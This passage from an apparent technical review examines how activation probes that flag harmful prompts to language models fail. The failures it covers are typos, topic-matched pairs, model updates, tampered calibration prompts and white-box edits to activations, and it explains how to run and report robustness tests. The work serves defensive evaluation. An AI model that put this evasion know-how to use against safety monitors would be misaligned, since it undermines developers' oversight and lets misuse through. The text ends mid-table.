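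The probe missed 42% of rewritten attacks even though the rewriting model had no access to the probe's internals and only one try at each prompt. Kramár and colleagues first tried a more elaborate method that gave the rewriting model feedback on whether it had succeeded, but found it did not work significantly better.

Some of these differences come from few examples. The rates for harmless multi-turn conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests the set contains 61 conversations. If so, the selected probe raised 7 false alarms and Flash raised 12. Kramár and colleagues also report wide error bars for the overall comparison and suspect that wrong labels explain some of the misses.

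A probe's design affected its error much more than its random starting weights did. Among the 100 copies of each probe, the typical copy of the best design had a weighted error of 2.5%, compared with 6.4% for the mean-pooled linear probe. Choosing the copy that did best on validation data, instead of a typical one, lowered the error by only 0.8 percentage points on average. A much better copy often existed, but this method did not find it.

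### How large a classifier a probe can replace

Anthropic's 2025 comparison is a better guide to how useful a probe is, because it includes text-reading classifiers of several sizes. Cunningham and colleagues trained probes and classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful, to recognise prompts that seek information about biological weapons. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 versions of a fixed set of dangerous questions, some altered in ways that the training data lacked. Another 2,500 came from human red-teamers and had drawn harmful replies. Many of the harmless test prompts looked harmful, so the detectors raised more false alarms than they would on ordinary traffic.

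Researchers often compare detectors by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't require choosing a threshold for each detector. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose two harmful prompts score 3 and 5, and two harmless ones score 1 and 4. The harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. The AUROC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for one that guesses at random.

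Ordinary AUROC gives most of its weight to false positive rates that no service would accept. Cunningham and colleagues therefore computed the area only over false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. They used a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%.

By this measure, the moving-average probe beat the classifier that needs about 2% of the main model's compute, but not the next larger one, which needs about 9%. Another probe did about as well by reading the activation at the end of a short question, added after the prompt, about whether the prompt is harmful. The added question raises that probe's compute to about 3% of the main model's. Retraining only the main model's last layer as a classifier did better than either probe and came close to a separate classifier that needs 25%.

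The classifiers with few retrained layers matched some fully trained classifiers on the test prompts but did worse than them on validation data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a larger model generalises better to unfamiliar prompts, and that this advantage doesn't appear on examples resembling the training data.

The red-teamers who produced the 2,500 recorded attacks were targeting other safeguards on Claude 3.5 models, whereas the probes read activations from Claude 3 Sonnet. Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes could do worse than separate classifiers under direct attack.

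### Topic, tone and the rule

A detector can do well on a test without recognising harmful intent if the harmful prompts differ from the harmless ones in topic or tone. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, checked for this by keeping the topic the same. He trained a simple probe on each of five open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on unrelated subjects, and set a threshold to catch about 95% of harmful requests. On a broad test set, the probes had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999.

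He then applied the same probes and thresholds to 70 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair are similar in topic and form, but only one asks for something harmful. For example, one might ask for help analysing a malicious program during an authorised investigation, and the other for help adapting the program for an attack. The AUROC fell to between 0.70 and 0.86. The probes still caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests, but they also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones (69 of 70 with one Llama model).

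The harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of pairs, so the probes did detect some difference within them. This doesn't help much when all requests share one threshold. Suppose the harmful request in a pair about malware scores 9 and the harmless one scores 7, while in a pair about fraud the scores are 5 and 3. The probe ranks both pairs correctly, but any threshold low enough to catch the harmful fraud request also flags the harmless malware request.

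When Schwarz chose new thresholds using other pairs, the average of the false positive and false negative rates was still 23% to 33%. More flexible probes trained on the same broad data flagged fewer harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. Probes trained on matched pairs did tell harmful requests from harmless ones in all three models he tried. The activations therefore contain the information needed, but training on broad data does little to make a probe use it. Google's training data include harmless security questions that resemble attacks, which may be why its selected probe flagged only 6.71% of such questions.

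Schwarz's test is small, and it uses pairs that language models wrote and he labelled himself. Two of the five models were also versions modified to stop them refusing. Simple classifiers based on words and characters lost accuracy on the pairs too, so the problem is not specific to activations.

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, studied detectors that check whether a case breaks a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. Their main data cover 20 areas of regulation and company policy, and each text contains a rule and a description of a case. They removed a field that stated the outcome, such as a fine. Their probe read one activation per text from a Llama model with about a billion weights. It scored each activation by its position along the line between the average activation for compliant cases and the average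 for violations.

They then changed the rule and fitted the probe again each time:

| Text given to the probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Case with the correct rule | 0.952 |
| Case with no rule | 0.955 |
| Case with the rule's words shuffled | 0.955 |
| Case with a rule from another area | 0.955 |
| Rule with no case | 0.563 |

Removing the rule made no significant difference in any of the 20 areas, although the task was to say whether the case broke that rule. Four larger models gave nearly the same result.

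Much of the score may come from tone. A direction in the activations that separates positive from negative film reviews reached an AUROC of 0.914 on the compliance cases, and a model that only counts words reached 0.896. Before running the experiments, Sadhu and colleagues required their probe to significantly outperform the best simple baseline in at least 12 of the 20 areas, but it did so in 11.

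They also built a test in which a detector has to combine the rule and the case, because neither alone is enough to give the answer. Suppose one rule requires a company to delete records within 90 days, and another requires it to keep them for at least 90 days. A company that deletes its records after 30 days breaks only the second rule, and one that keeps them for 400 days breaks only the first. Each rule and each case therefore appears once with a violation and once without.

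On 200 such sets of four, the existing probes had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.54, which is close to guessing. Probes trained on the new data did better, but the best reached only 0.67 and got all four answers right in 11% of sets, compared with about 6% by chance. A probe could detect from the activations whether the rule was relevant to the case, with a score of 0.90, but the direction that carried this information was unrelated to whether the case broke the rule.

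Text-reading classifiers had the same weakness. One, designed to take a written policy as input, located the relevant clause 91% to 95% of the time, but it changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases when the researchers replaced that clause with one that permitted the conduct. A general-purpose language model with 8 billion weights performed close to chance when it had to answer in a single token, but it reached an AUROC of 0.85 on a sample of 40 sets when it could reason step by step first.

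These results apply only indirectly to misuse detectors, which usually learn their developer's policy from labelled examples rather than a written rule. But the audit shows that a high AUROC is poor evidence that a detector has learned the policy's boundary, because a detector that responds to how bad a case sounds can also have a high AUROC.

### Ordinary typing errors

David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), of the security company Zenity, found in *Latent Undertow* that a typing error can make a large difference to a misuse detector, even though it changes neither the topic nor the intent of a request. They trained and tested a linear probe on 168,440 prompts from 29 public datasets. The malicious prompts included jailbreaks, scams and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text to hijack a model. The probe read a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B, only at the token that marks the end of the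 user's message.

David and colleagues then added about three typos to each test prompt, such as a letter from a neighbouring key, a misplaced capital or a wrong punctuation mark. At a false positive rate of 1%, the probe caught 97.4% of malicious prompts without the typos and 85.4% with them, so it missed more than five times as many. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so a developer who tracked only AUROC would hardly notice the change.

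The language models themselves mostly understood the misspelled prompts. David and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare three models' replies to 594 original and misspelled prompts. It judged that the model had understood the same request in 94.6% of cases, even though half of the comparisons involved much heavier misspelling.

To find the cause, the researchers measured how a single wrong letter changed the activations in those three models, using 100 ordinary prompts and four layers per model. At the misspelled token, the average angle between the activation vectors with and without the error was 43° to 56°, depending on the model and layer, while their lengths barely differed. For comparison, the activations at the end of two different prompts typically differ by about 35°.

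The angle bounds how far a linear probe's score can move. If an activation of length R turns by an angle θ without changing length, the distance between its old and new positions is

2R × sin(θ/2)

and the probe's score changes by at most this distance times the length of its list of weights. A turn of 50° moves the activation by 0.85R. A turn of 4.7°, which is what David and colleagues measured at the end of a message when the error was ten tokens earlier, moves it by only 0.08R.

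The disturbance fades to below 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens. But when a wrong punctuation mark comes at the very end, no tokens follow over which its effect can fade, and in the worst case it turned the activation that the probe reads by 26°. The probe failed because it read the activations at that final position, where late errors have their full effect.

Other probes support this explanation. The table shows how many percentage points of detection each one lost at a false positive rate of 1%. The last column shows a stress test with far more errors than most people would make, spread through the whole message.

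| Probe | A few errors, mostly near the end | Errors throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token only | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Linear, mean of last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, mean of all tokens | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Attention, all tokens | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| MultiMax, all tokens | 0.5 | 3.9 |

A small neural network that read only the last token lost 12.5 points, about as much as the linear probe, so a more flexible probe reading the same token doesn't help. Google's and Anthropic's probes score many tokens, which should protect them from a few errors near the end of a message. Errors throughout the message are harder to handle. A plain average gives the affected tokens the same weight as the rest, whereas attention and MultiMax can give more weight to tokens that still carry a clear signal.

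David and colleagues compared two fixes for developers who want to keep a single-token probe. Training the probe on prompts with random typing errors reduced the loss from 12 points to 3.7. Adding a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, and training the probe to read the activation at the end of it, reduced the loss to 0.6 points. Most of the disturbance has faded by the end of the added text. The system then discards this text and writes its reply from the original message, so the user sees no difference. Processing the added text took less than 4 milliseconds for a single request and about 70 to 135 milliseconds for a batch of 32.

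The added text also raised detection on correctly typed prompts from 97.4% to 99.3%, so it probably does more than let the disturbance fade. It resembles the added question in Anthropic's comparison, but its wording is generic and is not about harm.

Unfamiliar data reduced accuracy much more than typing errors did. When David and colleagues left one of the 29 datasets out of training and tested on it, AUROC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92 across five kinds of probe, even without typing errors. In the seven left-out datasets that contained both malicious and harmless prompts, the single-token probe caught only 38.9% of malicious prompts at a 1% false positive rate, or 47.2% with the added text. The original 97.4% was measured on prompts from sources the probe had already seen.

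The researchers tested the probes and repairs on one layer of one model. They do not claim that their mixture of errors matches what real users type, so the 12-point loss is better read as a stress-test result than as an estimate for live traffic.

### Frozen detectors after a model update

A detector can also become less accurate on the same prompts after the developer updates the model that supplies its activations. Training changes the model's weights, so the same prompt produces different activations, but a frozen detector keeps its own weights and threshold, which suited the old activations.

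An update can make the detector worse at ranking prompts, so more harmless prompts score above harmful ones and AUROC falls. It can also move all the scores up or down together. The ranking and AUROC then stay the same, but the old threshold is in the wrong place.

Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and harmful prompts have the same spread around a mean of 3. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless prompts and catches 75% of harmful ones. If an update lowers every score by 1, the same threshold flags only 0.04% of harmless prompts and catches 37% of harmful ones, but AUROC stays at 0.98.

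In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) measured how much worse probes rank inputs after a model is updated. Duan tested linear probes for four tasks, including recognising harmful requests and personal information, on two open-weight models, across 2,520 combinations of probe, layer and update. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, did little damage. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases and never fell below 0.70, Duan's threshold for an unusable probe.

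Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on new examples, lowered the probes' accuracy much more. Duan used LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases, or in 54% when the model had been quantized first, and about one probe in seven became unusable. Across all the updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 for 57% of the probes for personal information, the most affected type, compared with 36% of the probes for harmful requests.

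The information usually survived in the activations. When Duan retrained probes on the updated model in 42 of these cases, they typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also repaired probes without new labels by running the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones, so that the frozen probe received the kind of input it was trained on. Of 216 cases, 111 needed this realignment, and it repaired all of them. The standard for success was generous, since a probe only had to recover half of its lost AUROC or rise above 0.70, but the average results exceeded it. Probes for personal information returned to an AUROC between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally.

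In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set linear probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then ran 18 tests covering 16 updates between publicly released models. The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine tests, where most updates turned a base model (one that only continues text) into an assistant. In the other nine, where most updates changed an existing assistant, it at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

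The false positive rate rose most when Mistral-7B went from base model to assistant, from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by only 0.006. The probe also caught 79% of harmful prompts instead of 40%, because scores had risen for both harmful and harmless prompts. After a later update to the Mistral assistant, detection instead fell from 74% to 37%, while AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. A developer would be more likely to notice the first failure, because users would complain about harmless requests being flagged but not about harmful requests getting through.

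None of the 18 tests met Duan's criteria for a stale probe. Shire and Kim averaged activations over the prompt and used each probe's best layer, while Duan read only the last token and included six layers. This may partly explain why Shire and Kim found so little loss of ranking, since the typing-error study shows how fragile a single-token reading can be.

Shire and Kim explain most of the change with two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation of the scores of harmless prompts. If these are μ_0 and σ_0 before the update and μ_1 and σ_1 after it, their model moves an old score x to

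x' = μ_1 + (x − μ_0) × σ_1 / σ_0

and counts how many of the moved scores reach the threshold. They committed to this model before evaluating the second group of updates. Its estimate of the change in the false positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in 57 of 63 comparisons. In most of these the rate had barely moved, which makes the task easier, but the model also succeeded in 17 of the 22 where it had. A version that allowed only for the change in the mean succeeded in 9 of those 22.

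Model updates meant to improve safety can disturb a detector more than other updates do. After Shire and Kim briefly fine-tuned Mistral-7B on general instructions, the detector's false positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target. After equally brief fine-tuning on a safety dataset, it was 21 times the target.

A misplaced threshold is easy to repair. The developer keeps the harmless prompts that set the original threshold, scores them again with the updated model and chooses the threshold that flags 1% of them. In all nine tests in the first group, this brought the false positive rate back to within 2% of its target, for example 1.02% instead of 1%. However, the repair relies on the stored prompts staying intact. In Shire and Kim's tests, someone who tampered with 1% of them could leave the repaired detector flagging fewer than 2% of harmful prompts.

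Recalibrating a probe's threshold does not restore a lost ability to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. After the first Mistral update, the recalibrated probe caught 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% before the update at the same false positive rate. Typing errors cause a larger loss, with detection falling from 97.4% to 85.4% even when the threshold is set to give 1% false positives on misspelled prompts. A new threshold also failed on Schwarz's matched pairs. In each case, the developer has to change what the probe reads or how it is trained.

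Realignment has the opposite limitation. Shire and Kim tried two ways of fitting the map, and AUROC held up with both, but the false positive rate often missed its target. They ran the 18 tests described above and nine more on their own fine-tunes. The rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests with one method and in 13 with the other. A developer who realigns the activations therefore still has to check the threshold on harmless prompts and usually reset it.

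## How a white-box test is set up and scored

A white-box test measures how accurate a detector remains when a tester uses the internals of the model and the detector to look for misses. The result depends heavily on what the tester is allowed to change and what counts as a miss, so two careful tests of the same detector can produce very different figures.

The standard for such tests comes mainly from research on image classifiers. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain how to test a classifier against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make it err. They first ask for a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

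In a white-box test, the tester knows everything about the model and the detector. Carlini and colleagues justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that defenders should assume their opponents know how the system works. A defender may still keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. The weights of a deployed probe only partly meet these conditions. Retraining a probe takes little compute, but the new copy may share the old one's weaknesses, and users can learn a little about where the threshold lies from each refusal.

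### Four things a tester may change

The tester's capabilities depend on which numbers or words the tester may alter. The last column of the table assumes a commercial service whose developer runs both the model and the detector.

| What the tester changes | What the test measures | Who else could make this change |
|---|---|---|
| Text | How often a prompt gets past the detector | Any user |
| Input embeddings | Whether the detector would hold if prompts were not limited to real words | Nobody outside the company |
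| Activations | How close detected cases lie to the threshold | Nobody outside the company |
| Weights | Whether the detector still works after someone retrains the model | A customer whom the company lets fine-tune the model |

An input embedding is the list of numbers that the model looks up for a token before the first layer. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list. A tester who edits the embeddings directly can use values that lie between those of two tokens.

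People who run an open-weight or stolen model can make all four kinds of change, and this is a realistic threat to the model's own refusals. *TamperBench* (2026), a test suite for open-weight models, covers changes to both weights and activations and applies nine attacks to 21 models. But people who run the model themselves can also run it without a detector, so a test that edits activations doesn't represent a real attacker of the detector.

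Fine-tuning is the exception, because some companies let customers train a hosted model further on their own examples while the company keeps control of the detector. Ordinary fine-tuning can disturb a frozen probe, as we saw earlier. A white-box test of the weights measures how much worse the damage gets when someone causes it deliberately.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, give a second reason to run tests that no user could carry out. A tester can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, so the worst result found this way shows only that the true worst case is at least that bad. They borrow a principle from safety engineering, where designers test a building for loads well beyond those it should ever carry. On this view, changes to a model's internals stand in for text attacks that nobody has thought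 of yet.

Carlini and colleagues add that a tester who wants to refute a claim has to stay within the claim's limits. If a developer says that a detector withstands changes to text, a tester who defeats it by editing activations has learned something useful but hasn't refuted the claim.

### What counts as a failure

The detector fails only when it raises no alarm and the model's reply is still harmful and usable. Carlini and colleagues make the same point about malware scanners. Rewriting a malicious program until the scanner passes it achieves nothing if the program no longer does any damage.

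Suppose a tester alters 100 harmful requests and gets these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, usable reply | 25 | 15 |
| Refusal or useless reply | 15 | 45 |

The detector raised no alarm on 60 requests, but in 45 of them the user got nothing useful, so it failed on 15. A tester who counted every missing alarm as a failure would report 60. This mistake is especially easy to make when the tester edits activations or weights, because a large enough edit can stop the detector from raising an alarm and also make the model write nonsense.

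If a tester counted every harmful reply as a failure, the total would be 40. That total measures how often the model failed to refuse. The detector caught 25 of those replies, so it missed 15.

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) recommends measuring detection only on replies that a judge has labelled harmful. In the example, the detector caught 25 of 40 harmful replies, a detection rate of 62.5%. The safeguards as a whole stopped 85% of attempts, since only 15 of 100 succeeded, but using that figure for the detector would credit it with 60 attempts that produced nothing harmful anyway. The 85% could also fall sharply if the company later retrained the model and it refused less often, even if the detector stayed exactly as good as before.

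To fill in the top row of the table, the tester needs a copy of the system in which an alarm doesn't stop the model from finishing its reply, because a blocked reply can't be judged.

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* also recommends putting harmless requests in the same disguise as the harmful ones and counting how many the detector flags. If it flags 90% of disguised harmful requests and 85% of disguised harmless ones, it has mostly learned to recognise the disguise. That may be of some use, since few ordinary users write that way, but a new disguise could defeat the detector.

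### The margin of a linear probe

When the tester may edit activations, simple geometry shows how close a detected case is to being missed. A linear probe's score is s = w · x + b. If the tester adds a change d to the activation x, the score changes by w · d. For a change of a given length, this is largest when d points along the same line as w, and it then equals the length of w times the length of d. (The length of a list of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares.) The shortest change that brings the score to the threshold T therefore has the length

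margin = |s − T| / length of w

If a case scores 3 above the threshold and the weights have length 2, the margin is 3 / 2 = 1.5.

Dividing by the length of w makes different probes comparable. If a developer doubled all the weights, the constant and the threshold, the probe would make exactly the same decisions, but this case would score 6 above the threshold instead of 3. The length of w would also double, so the margin would still be 1.5.

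Testers should also give the margin as a share of the typical activation length at that layer. A margin of 1.5 is a drastic change if the typical length is 3, because it is half that length, but it is only 1.5% of a typical length of 100.

A tester can use the margins of many detected cases to work out how many could cross the threshold under any limit on the length of the change. Suppose five cases have margins of 0.4, 0.9, 1.5, 2.2 and 3.0. Two of them can cross with a limit of 1, and three with a limit of 2. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting this number against the limit as a full curve. For a single number, they suggest the mean or median margin, which is 1.6 or 1.5 here.

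For a linear probe, the margin is also a guarantee. If the margin is 1.5, changing that activation by less than 1.5 cannot hide the case from the probe. Another harmful prompt could still have a margin of 0.1, and Carlini and colleagues warn that guarantees of this kind cover only the examples someone has checked.

The formula assumes that the probe reads one activation and that the tester may change it in any direction. Pooling complicates this because the required change depends on how many tokens the tester can alter. If a linear probe averages 1,000 tokens, a tester who can change every token needs to move each by 1.5, but one who can change only a single token has to move it by 1,500. Reading every layer also complicates it, because a change at an early layer alters all the later ones.

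Nonlinear probes, such as polynomial and attention probes, have no such simple formula for the margin, so the tester has to search for a short change that flips the probe's verdict. If the search finds a change of length 2, the margin is at most 2, but a failed search doesn't prove that the margin is larger, because a better search might have succeeded.

### Why random noise is a poor substitute

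A cheaper test would be to add random changes and see whether the detector still raises an alarm. The trouble is that a random change points almost entirely in directions the probe ignores. In a space of n dimensions, the effect of a random change of length L on the score is zero on average, with a typical size (its standard deviation) of

length of w × L / √n

With 4,096 dimensions, √n is 64. A random change of length 1.5 typically moves the score in the example by 2 × 1.5 / 64, or about 0.05, while a change of the same length aimed at the threshold moves it by 3. A random change would have to be 64 times as long, with a length of 96, to typically move the score by 3.

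Running more random trials hardly helps. At length 24, which is sixteen times the margin, a random change typically moves the score by 0.75. To defeat the detector, it would have to move the score four times that far in the right direction, which happens about once in 32,000 tries. A tester who made 10,000 random changes of this length would probably see no failures and might conclude that the detector is very robust, even though a well-chosen change one-sixteenth as long would defeat it.

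Carlini and colleagues similarly point out that if any system fails once in a billion times, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. An attacker who deliberately looks for the failure has a better chance of finding it.

Random changes are useful as a baseline. If a detector misses many cases after random changes of the permitted size, it is fragile even without an adversary. If random changes cause failures that the directed search missed, the search is faulty.

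### Whether any text could do the same

A small margin means that a small change to the activations would defeat the detector, but there may be no prompt that produces that change. The user chooses from a fixed set of tokens, and each choice moves the activations to one particular point, so no prompt reaches the points in between.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved a version of this in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. They studied steering, in which someone with access to a model changes its behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its activations. Any real model has a finite number of possible prompts, but its activations could take infinitely many values, so prompts can produce only some of those values. They show that adding a steering vector almost surely results in activations that no prompt can produce. This holds for vectors chosen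 at random and for the kind researchers usually compute by subtracting the average activation of one set of prompts from that of another. Someone could pick a vector that makes the activations match another prompt's at one token, but the activations would then almost surely differ at the next.

They also tried to work backwards from activations to prompts in three small models. They recovered the original prompt from ordinary activations, but for steered activations they found no matching token, even at the first position. When they took the nearest token at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model responded to it as it would without steering.

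The theorem has limited relevance to detectors, though, because it covers only exact matches, and an attacker doesn't need to reproduce one particular activation. A linear probe's threshold divides the activation space in two, and any harmful prompt whose activation falls on the unflagged side evades the probe. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of near matches to future work, but their experiments show that text can get past a model's refusals without reproducing the steered activations. When they used a text-only method to do this, the model's activations moved further from the steered ones as the method began to work.

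A large margin doesn't prove that a detector is safe from text either, because a prompt can change activations by a large amount. In the typing-error study, one wrong letter turned the activation at that token by around 50 degrees. For an activation of length 10, that is a movement of about 8.5, more than five times the margin in the example. A movement of that size in a random direction would change the score by only about 0.3. But rewording a whole request moves many activations, and a person who keeps rewording it isn't choosing the changes at random.

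Mishra and colleagues conclude that testers should report results for text and for internal changes separately. One of their comparisons illustrates why. They tested a Llama model that other researchers had trained to withstand changes to its activations. On 572 harmful prompts, a simple text-based attack never got past its refusals, while steering did so 91% of the time. Anyone who combined the two figures into one score would misjudge the risk both from a customer and from someone who has the weights. (They judged the replies by matching strings of text, which can't establish whether a reply was any use.)

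Che and colleagues have evidence that attacks on a model's internals can still help predict how vulnerable it is to text attacks. They tested 65 versions of a Llama model with hazardous biology knowledge suppressed, 64 they had trained and one released by other researchers, and measured how much of that knowledge different attacks recovered. The better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best of five text attacks on 64 of the 65 versions. It also matched or beat a sixth text attack, which the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team, on 60 of the 65. When editing a version's embeddings or activations recovered more knowledge, the five text attacks also tended to recover more from that version.

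The two papers are compatible. Mishra and colleagues show that an internal attack doesn't prove that a matching prompt exists, and Che and colleagues show that models that are vulnerable to internal attacks are often vulnerable to text attacks too. It is uncertain how far this applies to detectors, because Che and colleagues tested 65 versions of a single model with 8 billion weights, none of which had a detector attached. The correlations were also weaker for the institute's secret attack, and the clearest that remained were for removing some of the model's weights and for fine-tuning it on harmless text.

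### How to read a failed attack

A tester's failure to defeat a detector does not show that the detector is robust. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal", because the developer has to show that no attack works but can only try some of them. Researchers quickly broke most of the defences against adversarial examples published up to 2019. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined thirteen defences to see whether their original tests had been adequate. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) again reports that most defences eventually proved ineffective against stronger attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) still described the problem as mainly one of method.

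An attack can fail because the search was weak. Researchers design and tune attacks against existing defences, so a standard attack may do badly against a new defence even if that defence is not robust. Carlini and colleagues see very limited value in tests with attacks that ignore the defence, and ask for adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence.

Sadhu and colleagues used a score computed from a language model's activations to choose among its candidate answers, and had an independent checker decide whether the chosen answer followed the instructions. A fixed attack, which didn't take the score into account, lowered the share of correct choices by only about one percentage point. An adaptive white-box attack on 20 prompts lowered it from 70% to zero. The checker still rejected 52 of 53 altered answers, so the attack had distorted the score without improving the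 answers. The fixed attack alone would have made the score look robust. The experiment used only one model, with about a billion weights.

The gradients may also have been uninformative. A tester who follows gradients needs small changes in an activation to produce visible changes in the output, and some detectors suppress those output changes without being more robust. Suppose a probe with a threshold of 0 and weights of length 40 gives an activation a score of 20. The activation is only 0.5 from the decision boundary. But if the tester uses the probability instead of the score, it is 99.9999998%, and its gradient is so close to zero that the search may never get started. Carlini and colleagues call this gradient masking. One sign of it is that attacks using less information do better than the white-box attack, even though a white-box tester can do everything a black-box tester can.

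Finally, the limit may have been too small. In the example with a margin of 1.5, a tester restricted to changes of length 1 is certain to fail against any linear probe with that margin, good or bad. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask testers to keep raising the limit until the attack succeeds every time. If the attack fails even with no limit, the test is broken, because the tester could always replace the activations of a harmful request with those of a harmless one. That replacement would silence the detector but also make the reply harmless, so it checks that the search works and isn't a detector failure in the full sense.

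Carlini and colleagues suggest other checks that a tester can run before believing a failed attack:

- Doubling the computing spent on the search should make no difference. If it finds more failures, the search had not finished.
- Raising the limit should never lower the success rate.
- The same attack should succeed against a detector that the tester knows to be weak.

A developer can pass all of these checks and still have missed the attack that would defeat the detector. The guidance warns that a completely ineffective defence could pass them all.

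Testers also have to combine the results of several attacks request by request. Suppose two attacks each defeat a detector on 30 of 100 harmful requests, with no overlap. The average success rate is 30%, but the relevant figure is 60%, the success rate of an attacker who can try both.

### What a report has to contain

A reader needs five things to interpret a white-box result: the access the tester had, the limits on the change, the effort spent, a baseline with random changes, and the detection rate before and after at the same false positive rate. An invented report on one probe might run like this:

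- Access: weights, activations and gradients of the model and the probe.
- Limits: changes to every token's activation at the layer the probe reads, each up to 4% of the average activation's length.
- Effort: two people for three weeks. Doubling the computing at the end found no further failures.
- Random baseline: 10,000 random changes of the same size per case. Detection stayed at 90%.
- Detection at a 0.1% false positive rate: 90% before the attack and 35% after it, counting only cases in which the reply stayed harmful and usable.

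Detection rates before and after a repair must be compared at the same false positive rate, because lowering the threshold also raises detection. Suppose the developer repairs this probe and reports that it now catches 60% of misuse under attack. If the false positive rate has risen from 0.1% to 2%, the improvement may come entirely from a lower threshold. For defences that reject inputs, Carlini and colleagues ask for the full curve of detection rate against false positive rate.

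The type of limit can change the result as much as its size. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tested detectors of adversarial images and described its test setup more fully than most papers. It attacked each detector directly, checked that every altered image stayed within its limit, and measured detection only on images that had fooled the classifier. At a false positive rate of about 5%, its detector caught 39% of altered images in one collection when the limit applied to each pixel separately, but only 3% when the limit applied to the total length of the change. In another collection, it caught 47% under the per-pixel limit and 62% under the total-length limit. The attack method also differed, so the limit may not explain the whole gap, but reporting only the first result would have been misleading.

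Carlini and colleagues also want researchers to publish their code and trained models so others can repeat the test. Doing this for a deployed misuse detector would be reckless because it would give every user white-box access. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) suggests a more workable arrangement, in which developers have outside organisations gather or assess the evidence, withhold sensitive details from parties who don't need them, and publish a redacted version.

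The institute's principles cover all safeguards against misuse, including detectors, and consist of five steps. The developer first states what the safeguards must achieve, preferably naming the people they should stop. The developer then describes the safeguards, which may restrict what the system does, restrict who can use it, or keep those two kinds of safeguard effective over time. The last three steps are to gather evidence, plan regular reassessment, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

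This adds to the 2019 guidance a standard for acceptable performance and a limit on how long a result holds. Carlini and colleagues explain how to measure a fall in detection from 90% to 35%, but a developer also needs to know whether 35% is acceptable, which depends on whom the detector has to stop and what other safeguards they would meet. Frozen detectors can lose their calibration when the model changes, and new jailbreaks appear, so a white-box result holds for one version of the model and one version of the detector.

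The institute accepts evidence about single components as well as about the whole system, so a white-box test of a detector fits into the third step. Connecting the test's result to the final decision is harder. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, May 2025) describes how a developer could make that connection with ordinary red-teaming. The testers estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, and the developer puts that estimate into a numerical model of the risk. A margin of 1.5 can't go into such a model, because nobody knows how to convert a distance between activations into hours of an attacker's work. The developer still needs testers who attack the system through text and record their time, but can use the margins to decide which kinds of request the testers should try first.

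## What white-box tests have found, and how repairs fare

Work published since 2024 shows that an adversary with white-box access can make activation-based detectors miss harmful inputs. The most useful evidence on how serious this is comes from papers that propose a detector and then test it against an opponent who knows how it works. Few papers do this. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) defers testing against automated searches for weaknesses to future work, and *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests detectors only against published jailbreaks, used by an attacker who knows nothing about the detector. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) list nine earlier detectors that read a model's activations and credit none of them with withstanding adaptive attacks.

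### Detectors tested by the people who propose them

Zhang and colleagues tested the older detector HiddenDetect and their own proposal, MTK. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) tested the older JBShield and their own proposal, RTV. In *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, Thapliyal (2026) tested a detector built on a state-space model, which reads a prompt one token at a time and keeps a running summary of it.

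In all the tests in the table, the tester had white-box access to the model and the detector. The third column shows what the tester could change.

| Detector | Model | Permitted change | False positive rate | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
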